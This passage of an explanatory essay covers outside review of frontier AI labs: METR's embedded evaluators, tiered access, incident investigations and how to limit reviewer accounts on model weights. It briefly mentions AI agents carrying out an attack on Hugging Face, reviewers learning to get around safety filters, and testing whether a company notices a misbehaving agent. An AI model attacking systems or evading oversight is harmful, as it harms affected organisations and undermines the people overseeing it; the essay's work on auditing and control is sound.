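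Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, but won't have employee-like access. So Anthropic applies a kind of least privilege to its reviewers, matching what each can see to its job.

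The company chooses its own examiner, which is an obvious weakness. But METR has shown that it will disagree in public. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that it did not think Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report "adequately supports its conclusion" about those risks. Among other problems, METR found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence.

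Capacity is a harder problem. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responds that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so he expects them to find real problems only in the areas they reach. Thezvi thinks evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

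Which areas the six choose matters for the question of permissions. METR's two reviews since the announcement cover the August Risk Report's sections on misalignment and automated research. METR lists no separate review of who can access the weights. Its team seems well placed to ask how many accounts have access and publish the number, unless it falls into one of the categories that Anthropic can remove.

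Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that his November essay also calls for government agencies or authorised third parties to test models and have the power to block those that pose an unacceptable risk. Under the October arrangement, METR can criticise Anthropic but can't stop it from doing anything.

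### Reviews after an incident

An outside review of an incident can go deeper than a general audit because its subject is narrower. In July 2026, METR published a guide covering the questions such investigations should answer, the access they might need and how to share the findings. In August it released a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack.

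An incident shows only one path through a company's network. Reviewers who look only at what the agents did may recommend closing that path and leave others open, as OpenAI did when it repaired its package service after the first break-in. To judge whether access was too broad, reviewers also need to work out what the agents could have reached but never tried to. This requires a list of permissions and connections from the day of the incident, because the company may have changed them within hours to contain the damage. A company that saves a dated copy of its permissions every night can give reviewers the copy they need.

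### Broad access for reviewers

All of these checks create accounts for outsiders, which conflicts with a company's effort to reduce the number of accounts with broad access. In the earlier invented example, just-in-time access cut exposure of the weights to 120 account-hours a week. Six reviewers with permanent access would add 1,008, raising the total to 1,128, more than nine times as much.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks of giving outside reviewers too much or too little access. Reviewers who are allowed to retrain a model and study its safety filters learn how to get around those filters, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Reviewers who see detailed output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Someone who reviews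 several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. But reviewers who see too little can miss dangerous capabilities, and the public has less reason to trust their results. The EU code asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it, so the paper proposes three levels, from only querying the model to examining and retraining it with comprehensive information about how it was built.

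The reviewer's own network also becomes a target. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes controls much like those a developer needs. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can query it or see its outputs, staff refer to unreleased models by code names, and periodic reviews catch access that should already have been withdrawn. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

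Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with measures other industries already use, including temporary accounts that expire automatically, least-privilege access for auditors and logs of every file they open. If the six reviewers in the example each had access for four hours a week instead of permanently, they would add 24 account-hours a week instead of 1,008.

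Read-only rights stop a reviewer, or a thief using the reviewer's account, from tampering with code or weights, but not from leaking any secrets they can read. They also rule out some of the most informative checks. For example, testing whether a company would notice a misbehaving agent involves imitating one, which requires more than read access. It makes sense to allow broader access for short exercises like METR's three-week ones, with an account that expires on the last day.

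If managers can read logs of every document a reviewer opens, they know what she is investigating and can prepare their answers, and employees may hesitate to send her anything. The company could restrict the logs to a small security team that isn't under review and let it examine them only after an alarm. Private interviews with staff, which METR has proposed, would also help because a conversation leaves no record on the company's network.

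The conflict is smallest when a reviewer checks how narrow access is, since she can count the accounts that can read the weights without reading the weights herself. She needs the company's list of accounts and permissions, which she could study on its premises because a copy held elsewhere would show intruders which accounts to target. She could then pick 20 accounts at random from those listed as having no access and watch an engineer try to open the weights with each. If one in ten of the accounts listed that way did have access, she would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. This test would miss accounts that aren't on the list, so she should also compare the list with cloud bills and login records, as engineers do when they look for forgotten applications.
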